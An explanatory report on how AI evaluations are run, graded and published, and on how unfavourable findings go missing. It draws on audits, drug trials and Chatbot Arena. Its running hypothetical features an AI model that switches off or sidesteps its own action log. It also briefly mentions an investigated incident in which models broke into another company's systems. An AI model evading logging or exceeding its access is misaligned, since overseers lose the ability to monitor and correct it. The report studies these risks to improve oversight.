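# Independent grading and the reporting of negative results in AI evaluations

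## How an AI evaluation is run, graded, written up and published

An AI evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Developers run evaluations before they release a model and publish some of the results in a system card, a document that describes the model and how it performed in testing. These are called first-party evaluations, while those run by outside organisations, such as universities, government institutes and specialist firms, are called third-party. Most people who rely on the published results could not repeat the tests, so they have to judge how far to trust the people who ran them.

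An AI evaluation involves choosing the test, running it, grading each outcome as a success or a failure, deciding what the grades mean, writing the report and approving it for publication. One company can do all six jobs. Rumman Chowdhury, head of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, told a workshop in 2024 that AI companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) similarly wrote in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the leading developers largely control what gets tested, who tests it, who pays, which results are released and how they are interpreted. They work for organisations that promote or carry out outside evaluation, so they have a stake in its wider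 use. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency with no such stake, judged companies' internal evaluations more mature than independent ones in *Independent Evaluations* (2024). It still thought internal evaluations unlikely to be enough, because companies that evaluate themselves may be more forgiving than outsiders.

### One evaluation from start to finish

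Suppose a company called Aldane has built a model that writes and runs software for customers. (Aldane and its numbers are invented.) A log records every action the model takes. Aldane's safety team worries that the model may switch the log off when logging slows a task down, so the team plans an evaluation to find out.

The safety team, the managers who want to sell the model, an outside evaluator or a regulator could choose the test. Whoever chooses it can determine much of the outcome in advance, by picking short tasks in which the log never interferes, or by testing an older version of the model without the tools that customers will have. The report can then be accurate even though the model could hardly have failed the test. One safeguard is preregistration, in which evaluators publish a dated record of what they will test and how they will analyse it before anyone knows the results.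 Kalkar and colleagues propose something similar, in which evaluators would write a plan covering the question, the version of the system, its intended use, the people it affects, the methods and the evidence needed for a conclusion. They would record the plan before testing starts, justify every later change, and report the findings of planned tests separately from those of further exploration. A plan that is recorded but not published is a weaker safeguard, since only people who hold the record can compare it with the report.

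Aldane chooses 200 tasks and runs each of them five times. Its own engineers can run them, an outside firm can run them over the internet, or the company can bring in an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems and staff. Each run produces a transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and did. Whoever runs the evaluation can abandon a batch that is going badly, reword the instructions and keep only the second batch. Runs also crash for ordinary technical reasons, and an engineer deciding which crashed runs to discard may discard those that look bad for the company without fully intending to.

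After the runs, a grader, which may be a person, an organisation or a model, decides whether each outcome counts as success or failure. Some transcripts are easy to grade because the model turned the log off. In others, it left the log running but sent the output to a file that nobody reads. The grader would count 60 of the 1,000 runs as failures under a strict rule and 20 under a lenient one, and a reader who sees only the total cannot tell which rule the grader used. AI graders also make errors of their own. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined three joint tests by government AI safety institutes. In one of them, a 2025 exercise on AI agents, the automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

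Someone then has to interpret the 60 failures in 1,000 runs. An analyst who prefers good news can compare the 6% failure rate with the 9% of Aldane's previous model and call it progress. Another can point out that a customer who gives the model 1,000 tasks a day should expect 60 gaps in the log every day. Interpretation also includes deciding how widely the result applies. Kalkar and colleagues would confine each finding to the version, uses and conditions the evaluators examined, so an updated model, or the same model in a different workplace, would need a new evaluation.

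The reporter, the party that writes up the results for readers, can change "switched off its own log in 6% of runs" to "occasionally departed from logging preferences". The report then goes for approval to Aldane's lawyers, security staff and chief executive, or to the director of the outside firm if the contract leaves the decision to that firm. The people who approve publication can delay the report until after the model's release or stop it. They can also ask for redaction, the removal of material from a report before publication at the request of the company under evaluation.

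The order of these steps matters because people working on later steps cannot restore what others removed in earlier ones. Even a careful reporter who receives 1,000 graded outcomes cannot know that an engineer discarded the first batch.

### Five kinds of independence

A company that calls an evaluation "independent" may mean any of several arrangements, and it helps to ask about each separately.

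Financial independence means that the evaluator does not depend on fees from the company it tests. Kalkar and colleagues want to use a common fund to separate the payer from the evaluator. They would also forbid evaluators to sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. This rule is modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars US financial auditors from selling certain other services to their clients.

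Even if a fund pays the grading firm, the firm still has a reason to please Aldane if Aldane may choose it. Kalkar and colleagues write that outside evaluations of the leading developers usually happen because the developer agreed to or commissioned them, and that the developer sets the terms in either case. They also observe that there are few qualified evaluators, and that this group overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff and contractors.

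An evaluator who sees only what the developer chooses to show is "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them", a phrase that Kalkar and colleagues take from Smith, McKenzie and Jones. Even evaluators who work on the developer's premises can still have limited access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. They were investigating an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

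Independence of method covers the choice of tasks, the scoring rules and the analysis. Independence of publication means that evaluators can report what they found, in their own words, without the company's consent. Adan and colleagues add continuity as a condition, because an evaluator whose access lapses when a project ends cannot repeat the test on the next model.

An evaluator can have one of these without the others. For the 2025 exercise on AI agents, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and its staff are listed as co-authors of the published report. According to the records that Adan and colleagues studied, a lead institute ran Kenya's tasks, and they were scored with the lead institutes' instruments. Kenya therefore shared in the method and the authorship but had no documented means of running the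 test itself. Adan and colleagues note that the records do not show whether Kenya wanted this division of labour, and that Canada, a much richer country, held a similar position. Researchers from Masakhane, an African research community, designed a benchmark called Uhura and wrote up the results, but they used the OpenAI and Anthropic models through commercial interfaces and so could not look inside them. They relied on free credits from OpenAI, and there is no record that OpenAI had to renew them.

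Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects. They never found more than partial independence when evaluators controlled the design of an evaluation but not the computing, funding and model access it depended on. They concede that this pattern results partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence.

### Two meanings of "negative result"

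A negative result can be an unfavourable finding, one that reflects badly on the system or its developer, such as a finding that Aldane's model switches off its log. It can also be a null result, which means that the evaluators did not find the effect, capability or danger they were testing for. In a drug trial, a null result is usually also unfavourable, because a drug that shows no effect is bad news for its maker. In a test for danger, a null result is good news for the developer, as when evaluators do not catch Aldane's model tampering with its log.

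A developer therefore has a reason to omit or play down an unfavourable finding. It has an equally good reason to publish a null result from a danger test and overstate it, so that "we found no tampering" becomes "the model does not tamper". The value of a null result depends on how likely the test was to catch a real danger, and twenty short tasks in which the log never interferes with the model's work would clear almost any model. Readers who have learned from medicine to worry about unpublished null results also have to worry here about null results that get too much publicity.

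Kalkar and colleagues want evaluations to have another outcome besides pass and fail, for questions the evaluators could not assess. They would treat a well-supported finding of insufficient evidence as a valid result, because otherwise a company could withhold information from the evaluators and benefit from a null result. They would also require evaluators to disclose when no sufficiently reliable method exists for a question.

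### How a result goes missing

An omission is a test, run or finding that exists but that readers of the report never learn about. Strictly, the first item below doesn't fit this definition, since a test that nobody ran has no result to leave out, but readers are left equally ignorant. The items differ in what evidence they leave for an investigator to find.

- **Never tested.** Aldane suspects that tampering grows with the length of the task and tests only short ones. Nothing remains except a gap in the plan, if there was a plan.
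- **Tested but not recorded.** An engineer tries a dozen long tasks one afternoon, watches the log go dark and writes nothing down. Only colleagues' memories can bring this back.
- **Recorded but not reported.** The abandoned first batch sits on Aldane's servers, transcripts and all, and the system card does not mention it. An outsider with enough access can find it.
- **Reported in softened words.** The finding is in the report, but few readers would recognise it. Anyone who can read the transcripts can check the wording against them.
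- **Redacted.** The evaluator wrote the passage and the company had it taken out. At least two parties know what it said, and the published report may or may not show that something is gone.

### What a clean report is worth

The damage from missing findings can be worked out with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence. Suppose that a reader starts with a 20% probability that a model like Aldane's has a serious flaw. The test detects a flaw 70% of the time when there is one, and it gives a false alarm for 5% of sound models. Call a report clean if it contains no unfavourable finding, and let *s* be the share of unfavourable findings that the reporter drops, publishing a clean report instead. Then:

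P(flaw given a clean report) = 0.20 × (0.30 + 0.70*s*) ÷ [0.20 × (0.30 + 0.70*s*) + 0.80 × (0.95 + 0.05*s*)]

In whole numbers, 200 of 1,000 such models have the flaw and 800 do not. The test flags 140 of the flawed models and 40 of the sound ones, so 60 flawed and 760 sound models test clean. Each time the reporter leaves out a finding, a flagged model is reported as clean too.

| Unfavourable findings dropped | Clean reports on flawed models | Clean reports on sound models | Probability of a flaw after a clean report |
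|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 760 | 60 in 820, or 7% |
| Half | 130 | 780 | 130 in 910, or 14% |
| All | 200 | 800 | 200 in 1,000, or 20% |

In the last row, the reader's estimate stays at the initial 20%, because every model received a clean report and the reader can't use it to tell flawed models from sound ones. The grading was as honest in that row as in the first. Honest grading still has some value to Aldane, whose staff see the real results, but it adds nothing for outsiders if the reporter filters completely. A reader who assumes full publication may even end up worse off than with no report, believing 7% when the right figure is 20%.

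Better testing does not fix selective reporting. If Aldane had a perfect test, one that caught every flaw and never raised a false alarm, but the reporter dropped half of the unfavourable findings, a clean report would leave an 11% probability of a flaw. That is worse than the 7% from the mediocre test with everything published. The formula also shows how far a null result can be overclaimed. If the test detects only 10% of flaws, a clean report lowers the probability from 20% to 19%, even when the reporter publishes everything.

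### When silence is bad news

In these calculations, the reporter replaced a bad report with a clean one. A company can also publish nothing, but a well-known argument in economics holds that this should not help it. Suppose every company knows its own result and can prove it. The company with the best result publishes. Readers then infer that the silent companies are worse on average than they had thought, which gives the next-best company a reason to publish too. This continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain by publishing, and readers can infer its result from its silence. Economists call this unravelling. In *Certification Design with Common Values*, Asseyer and Weksler (2024) credit the argument to Viscusi, Grossman and Hart, Grossman, and Milgrom, who published it between 1978 and 1981.

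With Aldane's numbers, the inference can be strong. Suppose developers publish every clean result and withhold the rest, and a reader knows that all 1,000 models took the test. Results are then missing for 180 models, 140 of which have a flaw, so a missing result should raise the reader's estimate of the chance that a model is flawed from 20% to 78%.

Sellers in real markets often do not disclose in this way, and Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the research, list the reason as their first theoretical question. Part of the answer is how the audience reacts to silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a game in which one player held private information and could reveal it to another. The senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many of the receivers were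 not suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback on how their guesses had turned out, and readers of AI evaluations seldom get such feedback.

Even a properly suspicious reader cannot judge a company's silence without knowing what it tested. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. As *Certification Design with Common Values* summarises one of his results, sellers with bad information about their own quality can hide among sellers who have none. Suppose that only half of the 1,000 developers ran the test, and readers cannot tell which half. The silent group now contains 500 developers with nothing to report and 90 withholding bad results, and the probability of a flaw after silence is 29% instead of 78%.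 If one developer in ten ran the test, it is 21%, close to the reader's initial estimate. The disclosure of scope and method that the NTIA insists on from auditors therefore helps readers both understand an audit's result and recognise when a missing result may be hiding a flaw.

A market in evaluations may not clear up this ambiguity by itself. In Asseyer and Weksler's model, a profit-maximising certifier designs its service so that some sellers learn the quality of their goods and others do not, which makes it possible for sellers to hide bad results. A regulator who wanted the most transparency would choose a less precise test, because more sellers would then obtain certificates and the market would learn more overall. The model concerns sellers of goods in general and is not a forecast about AI companies, but it shows that paying for more precise tests and informing the public are different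 aims.

Pressure to publish can also cause omissions earlier, when a company decides how thoroughly to test. NTIA reports an objection from BSA, a software industry association, that companies would examine themselves less thoroughly and uncover fewer problems if the law forced them to publish their internal assessments. BSA is an interested party, and its objection does not show how large the effect would be. But the incentive is real, because a company that expects readers to punish a bad result can choose not to look for one.

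Silence is also weaker evidence when a company has honest reasons for it. Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* considers information whose release would itself reduce a firm's value, which gives the firm a reason to disclose selectively. AI companies have such trade secrets, and some details of a test could expose weaknesses in a company's security. If Aldane and its rivals withheld a quarter of their clean results for these reasons, along with all of the bad ones, the probability that a flaw lay behind a company's silence would fall from 78% to 40%. A company with something to hide would then benefit, because readers would be more likely to attribute its silence to legitimate secrecy.

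Charnock and colleagues try to let developers withhold information for honest reasons without letting them use those reasons as cover. They would give the developer a narrow right to redact sensitive information, leave editorial control with the evaluator, and have the evaluator indicate whether any redaction is material to the report's conclusions. The most minimal disclosure they consider, short of none at all, is a statement that a review took place. The statement contains no findings, but readers learn from it that results exist, which they need to know before they can infer anything from the lack of published findings. Neither measure covers tests that Aldane never ran or runs that its engineers never recorded, because an evaluator can only flag the removal of something it has seen.

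## What a trial of environmental auditors and the record of drug trials show about independence

The calculations about Aldane used a guess for the share of unfavourable findings that a reporter drops. Researchers in other fields have measured such shares in real reports. A group of economists also ran an experiment in western India to test whether changing auditors' terms of work makes them more honest.

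### Auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that are likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied the system when each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the board.

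The scheme had rules against abuse. The board recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants could still choose a lenient auditor, and an auditor known for leniency could expect more work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the economists estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in their sample, cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably did not take all the readings they reported. The board assumed the numbers were unreliable and gave the reports only a cursory review.

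Duflo and colleagues designed a different system with the board and tested it in 2009 and 2010 on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left 240 under the old one. Each plant in the new system had to accept an auditor whom the researchers picked at random. Every auditor received the same fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool raised for the study, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges that never audited these plants made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, at the same outlets and usually within a couple of weeks.

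In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the colleges' readings received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter received 40,000, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000, so that the average fee stayed the same.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for particles in chimney gas, and 73% as between three quarters of the limit and the limit. The colleges found 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. The auditors had apparently made up readings low enough to pass but not low enough to attract attention. They also failed to identify some very clean plants, perhaps because making up a reading cost less than taking one.

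The researchers' estimates for all the pollutants together work out roughly as follows.

| | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80%, but auditors under the new system still reported a suspicious number of readings just below the limit.

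Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine of them in 2009 and fifteen in 2010. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems and found that readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new one. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. (The within-firm comparison on a stricter measure, the gap between an auditor's reading and the college's, pointed the same way but was too imprecise to rule out chance.) An evaluator's good reputation is only a partial defense of an AI evaluation, because the same evaluator may report differently for a client who can dismiss it.

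Plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system than under the old. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, and researchers use it to combine pollutants measured in different units.) Most of the drop was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which was also too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the board keeps its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in more than 70% of cases when a reading exceeded ten times the limit, and in less than 10% when the reading was only slightly over.

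The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on honesty. The estimated fall depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, though they gave reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine. A summary for policymakers by J-PAL, the four economists' research network, leaves out some of this caution. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the fall at 28% for "air and water pollutants" and does not mention that the result for air was not statistically significant.

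### How much of the effect came from separation

The new system introduced random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat measurements together, then added pay for accuracy a year later, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. Duflo and colleagues explain that they had too few plants to test the changes separately. The auditors' fee also nearly doubled, which makes it hard to separate the effect of who pays from the effect of the amount.

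The economists doubt that some of the changes would have achieved much alone. An auditor who got a higher fee but faced no repeat measurements could keep the money or pass some of it back to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, those with a reputation for leniency would win clients even with repeat measurements. Random assignment at the old fee would have left auditors unable to afford the readings.

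Auditors under the new system reported higher pollution from the first season, before their pay depended on accuracy, so some of the effect occurred without the bonus. When the bonus began, the pollution they reported rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. The researchers treat this as weaker evidence, because they did not randomise the timing of the bonus and something else might have changed that season. They also found tentative signs that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system after the colleges had rechecked one of the auditor's clients. This evidence suggests that checking and rewarding accuracy matter, but it does not isolate the effect of no longer letting plants choose and pay their auditors.

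The experiment is therefore good evidence for a package of reforms in which the company neither chooses nor pays its auditor and someone else checks the auditor's work. It is much weaker evidence for changing only who pays, and supporters of a common fund for AI evaluators should not cite it for that. The old system was also so corrupt that almost any serious reform had a lot to improve, and there is less to improve among evaluators who already report honestly.

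Repeat measurements would be harder to use in AI evaluation. In Gujarat, a second team could go back to the same chimney with the same type of instrument and get a comparable number. A second grader can do something similar with Aldane's transcripts when the question is whether the model switched off its log. It is harder when the question is whether sending the log to a file that nobody reads counts as tampering, and harder still when it is whether all the evidence together shows that the model is safe to sell. If two experts disagree about that, neither opinion can serve as the correct reading, and a bonus for agreeing with the checker would reward evaluators for guessing what the checker thinks.

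The repeat measurements also did not solve the problem of plants preparing for audits. Auditors arranged their visits in advance under both systems, so a plant could run its cleaning equipment or turn down its boilers for the day. An AI company that supplies an unusual version of its model for testing has a similar advantage.

Random assignment needs enough auditors who can do the same job. The experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, but few organisations can evaluate a leading AI model. Those organisations may also need months to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better in fields where auditors need time to get to know a client, and give the example of a financial auditor learning a client's books.

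The reform also didn't significantly change how many plants failed to file an audit, which was between 26% and 36% of each group in a given year. Some of these plants had closed or disputed that the rules applied to them. But Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty plants under the old system chose not to file because they had the most to fear from the board's penalties. Honest auditors could not help with these plants, because the board received no audits from them.

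The board adopted the main changes anyway, according to 3ie (2019), a funder of development research that helped pay for the experiment. It approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecking in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015. J-PAL reports that software now assigns the auditors so that neither they nor officials can influence the choice. However, the experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warned that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors.

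### The drug regulator's files

A missing report is easier to notice if someone outside the company knew about the test before it began. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) knows about trials of new drugs in advance. A company must register every trial it intends to use in an application to sell a drug, along with a protocol that states in advance what it will measure and how it will analyse the data. Afterwards it must report the results from those methods and hand over the raw data, which the FDA's statisticians reanalyse. The company still pays for the trial and runs it, but it can't hide a registered trial from the FDA or decide after seeing the results which measure was most important.

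Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared these files with what doctors could read in medical journals. They collected the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004, which covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients. They looked for a journal article about each trial, matching them by details such as the dose, number of patients and lead investigator. When they found no article, they asked the manufacturer. For each trial with an article, they compared the FDA's verdict with the result the article reported first.

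| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive, against the FDA's verdict | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A trial counts as positive if the drug beat a placebo on the main measure named in the protocol. The questionable group includes trials that failed on the main measure but succeeded on several secondary ones. Of the 51 articles, 48 (94%) reported positive trials, while the FDA counted 38 of 74 trials (51%) as positive. For 33 of the 36 trials that the FDA did not consider positive, the journals either published nothing or reported a positive result. If Aldane reported its unfavourable findings as rarely as the journals did, readers would not learn of 92% of them.

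A search for missing articles would have found only part of the problem, because 11 of the published articles presented a trial as positive when the drug had not significantly beaten the placebo on the protocol's main measure. Nine of these articles left that result out, and the other two gave it less prominence than a more favourable one. Readers could discover the switch only if they knew what the company had originally promised to measure.

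The drugs did better than the placebos, but the journals made the advantage look about a third larger than it was. Researchers express this advantage as an effect size, here the difference between the average patient in each group in standard deviations. Across all 74 trials in the FDA's files, the effect size was 0.31. Across only the trials that had articles, it was 0.37 using the FDA's numbers and 0.41 using the articles' numbers. A little over half of the exaggeration therefore came from the missing trials, and the rest from how articles reported the trials they covered.

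Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies and researchers had failed to submit the disappointing trials, journals had rejected them, or both. The study therefore cannot measure how much the companies' financial interest contributed. It is better evidence of the value of having an outside body hold a full record, because the FDA's files revealed the gap even though companies had sponsored the trials.

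However, those files already existed while doctors were reading the journals. For the eight older drugs, Turner's team relied on paper copies that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. An AI regulator with a complete set of test results would likewise do little for the public if it didn't publish them. A file also contains only what the law or a contract requires a company to submit, so informal tests could still be left out.

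A later study by some of the same researchers found that reporting had improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of their 30 trials positive, and articles reported all 15 as positive. Articles reported 7 of the other 15 faithfully (47%), compared with 11% for the older drugs. (The 11% is 4 of 37 trials, where the original paper has 3 of 36.) Articles exaggerated the effect size by 0.05, down from 0.10, and the exaggeration vanished when the researchers kept only the doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved.

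Six of the eight remaining trials had no article at all. The other two, both of a drug called desvenlafaxine, appeared only in an article that pooled them. The article used a method other than the main one to account for patients who dropped out. This produced a significant combined result, which was reported in the abstract. The separate results, neither of them significant, started on the fifth page of the results section. Five of the six unpublished trials tested another drug, vilazodone, while the two most recently approved drugs had no reporting problems. With so few drugs, the improvement may be due in large part to the practices of a few companies.

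Leading medical journals announced in 2004 that they would publish only trials that researchers had registered in advance, and a 2007 US law made public registration compulsory for many trials. Turner and colleagues think such policies played a major part in the improvement, but they concede that lawsuits and bad publicity might have caused it anyway. Enforcement has been weak. By their account, the US government had left uncollected more than $5 billion in fines accrued under the 2007 law.

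### Accepting a paper before its results exist

Even with a public register, the people who decide whether to submit or accept an article usually know how the study turned out. With registered reports, which Turner and colleagues recommend, researchers send a journal their question and methods before they carry out the study. Reviewers judge the plan, and if the journal accepts it, the journal commits to publishing the results whatever they are, as long as the researchers follow the plan.

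Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared the two ways of publishing in psychology. They checked whether the first hypothesis was supported in each of 152 randomly sampled ordinary papers and the 71 registered reports that had appeared by November 2018. It was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

Some arithmetic suggests that 96% is too high to be honest. Let *t* be the share of tested hypotheses that are true and *p* the power of the studies, which is the probability that a study detects an effect that really exists. If each test has the usual 5% chance of a false positive, then:

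Share of positive results = *tp* + 0.05(1 − *t*)

Even if every hypothesis were true, the share of positive results could not exceed the studies' statistical power, so a 96% positive rate would require a power of at least 96%. But Scheel, in *Positive result rates in psychology*, describes the power of psychological studies as notoriously low. She writes that the mismatch could arise because researchers leave failed studies unpublished, try different analyses until one succeeds, or write the hypothesis after seeing the data. The 44% rate in registered reports can be explained without these practices if the studies had 80% power and about half of the hypotheses were true.

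The 52-point gap between the formats is harder to interpret, because researchers choose which one to use. They may prefer registered reports for repeating experiments whose results they doubt, or for testing ideas they think could easily fail. If 90% of the hypotheses in ordinary papers were true and the power were again 80%, complete and honest reporting would produce 73% positive results. The choice of hypotheses would then explain more than half of the gap. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens claim only that less publication bias, fewer false positives or both plausibly explain part of the gap.

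Two years later, O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, still saw relatively little evidence on whether registered reports were working as intended. She set out to compare them with closely matched ordinary papers, which is fairer than comparing them with a random sample. Matching can account for differences visible in the published papers, but it's harder to match papers on how confident the researchers were beforehand.

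Like the Gujarat reform, registered reports combine several changes. Reviewers can improve a study before it starts, the researchers commit to an analysis, and the journal commits to publishing the results. The comparison supports deciding on publication before anyone knows the results, but it can't separate the effect of that decision from the effects of a fixed plan and better methods.

Under a similar arrangement, Aldane would agree before the first run to publish the results on log tampering, however bad they are. This goes further than preregistration, which lets readers notice that a result is missing but does not oblige anyone to publish it. A psychology journal risks little by promising to print a failed hypothesis, whereas Aldane would be promising to publish possible evidence against its own product. It would have a strong reason to break that promise unless the evaluator or someone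 else outside the company could publish without its consent.

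## Private testing before publication: the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor to the website types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. University researchers launched the site in 2023. It later became a company, first called LMArena and now called Arena.

On Chatbot Arena, strangers cast the votes and the site's operators turn them into ratings, so developers have no say in the grading. But a developer could enter many unreleased versions of a model under code names, see how each scored, and release only one. The public then saw one score and did not learn how many other versions had been tested.

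### How votes become ratings

The operators use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks chess players and sports teams. It gives each AI model a rating, chosen so that the ratings fit the recorded votes as closely as possible, and a win against a strong opponent counts for more than a win against a weak one. If models A and B have ratings *R*(A) and *R*(B), then:

Probability that a visitor prefers A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*R*(B) − *R*(A)) ÷ 400))

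If model A leads model B by 100 points, visitors should prefer A about 64% of the time, compared with about 51% for a 10-point lead. Each rating also has some random error because it is based on a limited number of votes.

### Finding the private models

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million of these contests, or "battles", covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer battles than its rivals. When they asked the operators about this in November 2024, they learned that some companies were testing several private variants at once.

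The operators' published data left out battles with private models, so the researchers wrote a program that used the website as a visitor would. It collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025. The program asked the models "Who are you?", and the researchers attributed a private model to a company if its answers consistently named that company. The question also kept the program from affecting the rankings, because the site discards votes when a model reveals its identity.

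On the main leaderboard, Singh and colleagues attributed 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. They found 16 more from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. They could not attribute 14 private models to anyone.

These counts are estimates. Models can misstate who made them, and some of LMArena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT. Two of Meta's 27 variants were each identified from a single answer. Another company's model could also name Meta if it was built on Llama, Meta's family of freely downloadable models. The three months included Meta's preparations for Llama 4, so the study probably overstates how far Meta's use of private testing exceeded other companies'. Still, the operators did not dispute the figure of 27 in their detailed reply to the study.

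A more serious limit is that the researchers never saw the private scores. They showed that Meta could choose among 27 results, but not that it chose the highest. They found the variants only because the private models were answering real visitors, and outsiders can't detect tests inside a company this way.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose that Aldane, the invented company from earlier, enters *N* variants with the same true rating, *μ*. Each receives a rating of *μ* plus a random error with a standard deviation of *σ*. Aldane releases the variant with the highest rating. Any one error is as likely to be positive as negative, but the released variant's error is probably positive.

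If the errors follow the normal distribution, the chance that one of them is below *x* standard deviations is Φ(*x*), and the chance that all *N* are is Φ(*x*)^*N*. The expected value of the largest error, in standard deviations, is therefore:

*m*(*N*) = ∫ *x* · *N* · φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*)^(*N*−1) d*x*

Here φ is the normal density, and the integral runs over all values of *x*. Aldane's published rating has an expected value of *μ* + *m*(*N*)*σ*. For a single variant, *m* is 0, so the rating is unbiased. The value of *m* is about 1.5 for 10 variants and about 2 for 27.

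To convert this into rating points, we need *σ*. Singh and colleagues show that for evenly matched models, *σ* is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, which gives 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

| Equally good variants tested | Expected largest error, in standard deviations | Expected gain after 1,000 votes each | Expected gain after 3,000 votes each | Chance of outscoring an equally good rival tested once |
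|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points | 67% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points | 91% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points | 96% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points | 98% |

The last column can be calculated without an integral. Aldane's 27 variants and the rival's one model are equally good, so each of the 28 is equally likely to score highest, and the chance that the top scorer is Aldane's is 27 in 28.

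Visitors would prefer a model with a true lead of thirteen points in only 52% of battles, and the leaderboard's ranks account for overlapping margins of error. But The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes work by researchers at MIT and IBM, who changed the leader in one Chatbot Arena dataset by removing two of its 57,477 votes.

The gain from luck also shrinks if people keep voting after the release. Suppose Aldane's chosen variant receives another 3,000 votes. The expected gain falls from 13 points to about 6 if the operators pool them with the first 3,000, and to zero if they discard the old votes.

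### When the variants differ

The variants a company tests usually differ in quality. Suppose the true ratings of Aldane's 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each variant gets 3,000 votes, which gives its rating a standard error of about 6.3 points. The measured ratings will then have a standard deviation of about 21 points (the square root of 20² + 6.3²), and the highest should be about 42 points above the average.

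The top variant probably scored well mainly because voters liked it more. If Aldane releases that same variant, about 38 of the 42 points are a real advantage with Arena's voters and about 4 are luck, so Singh and colleagues go too far in calling the whole of such an increase bias. Collecting more votes would not remove the 38 points. They mislead only readers who take them for something else, such as proof that Aldane's models are usually this good, or that the model is better at work Arena's visitors seldom ask about.

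The researchers also entered two copies of one of their own models, Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the operators that the copies were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

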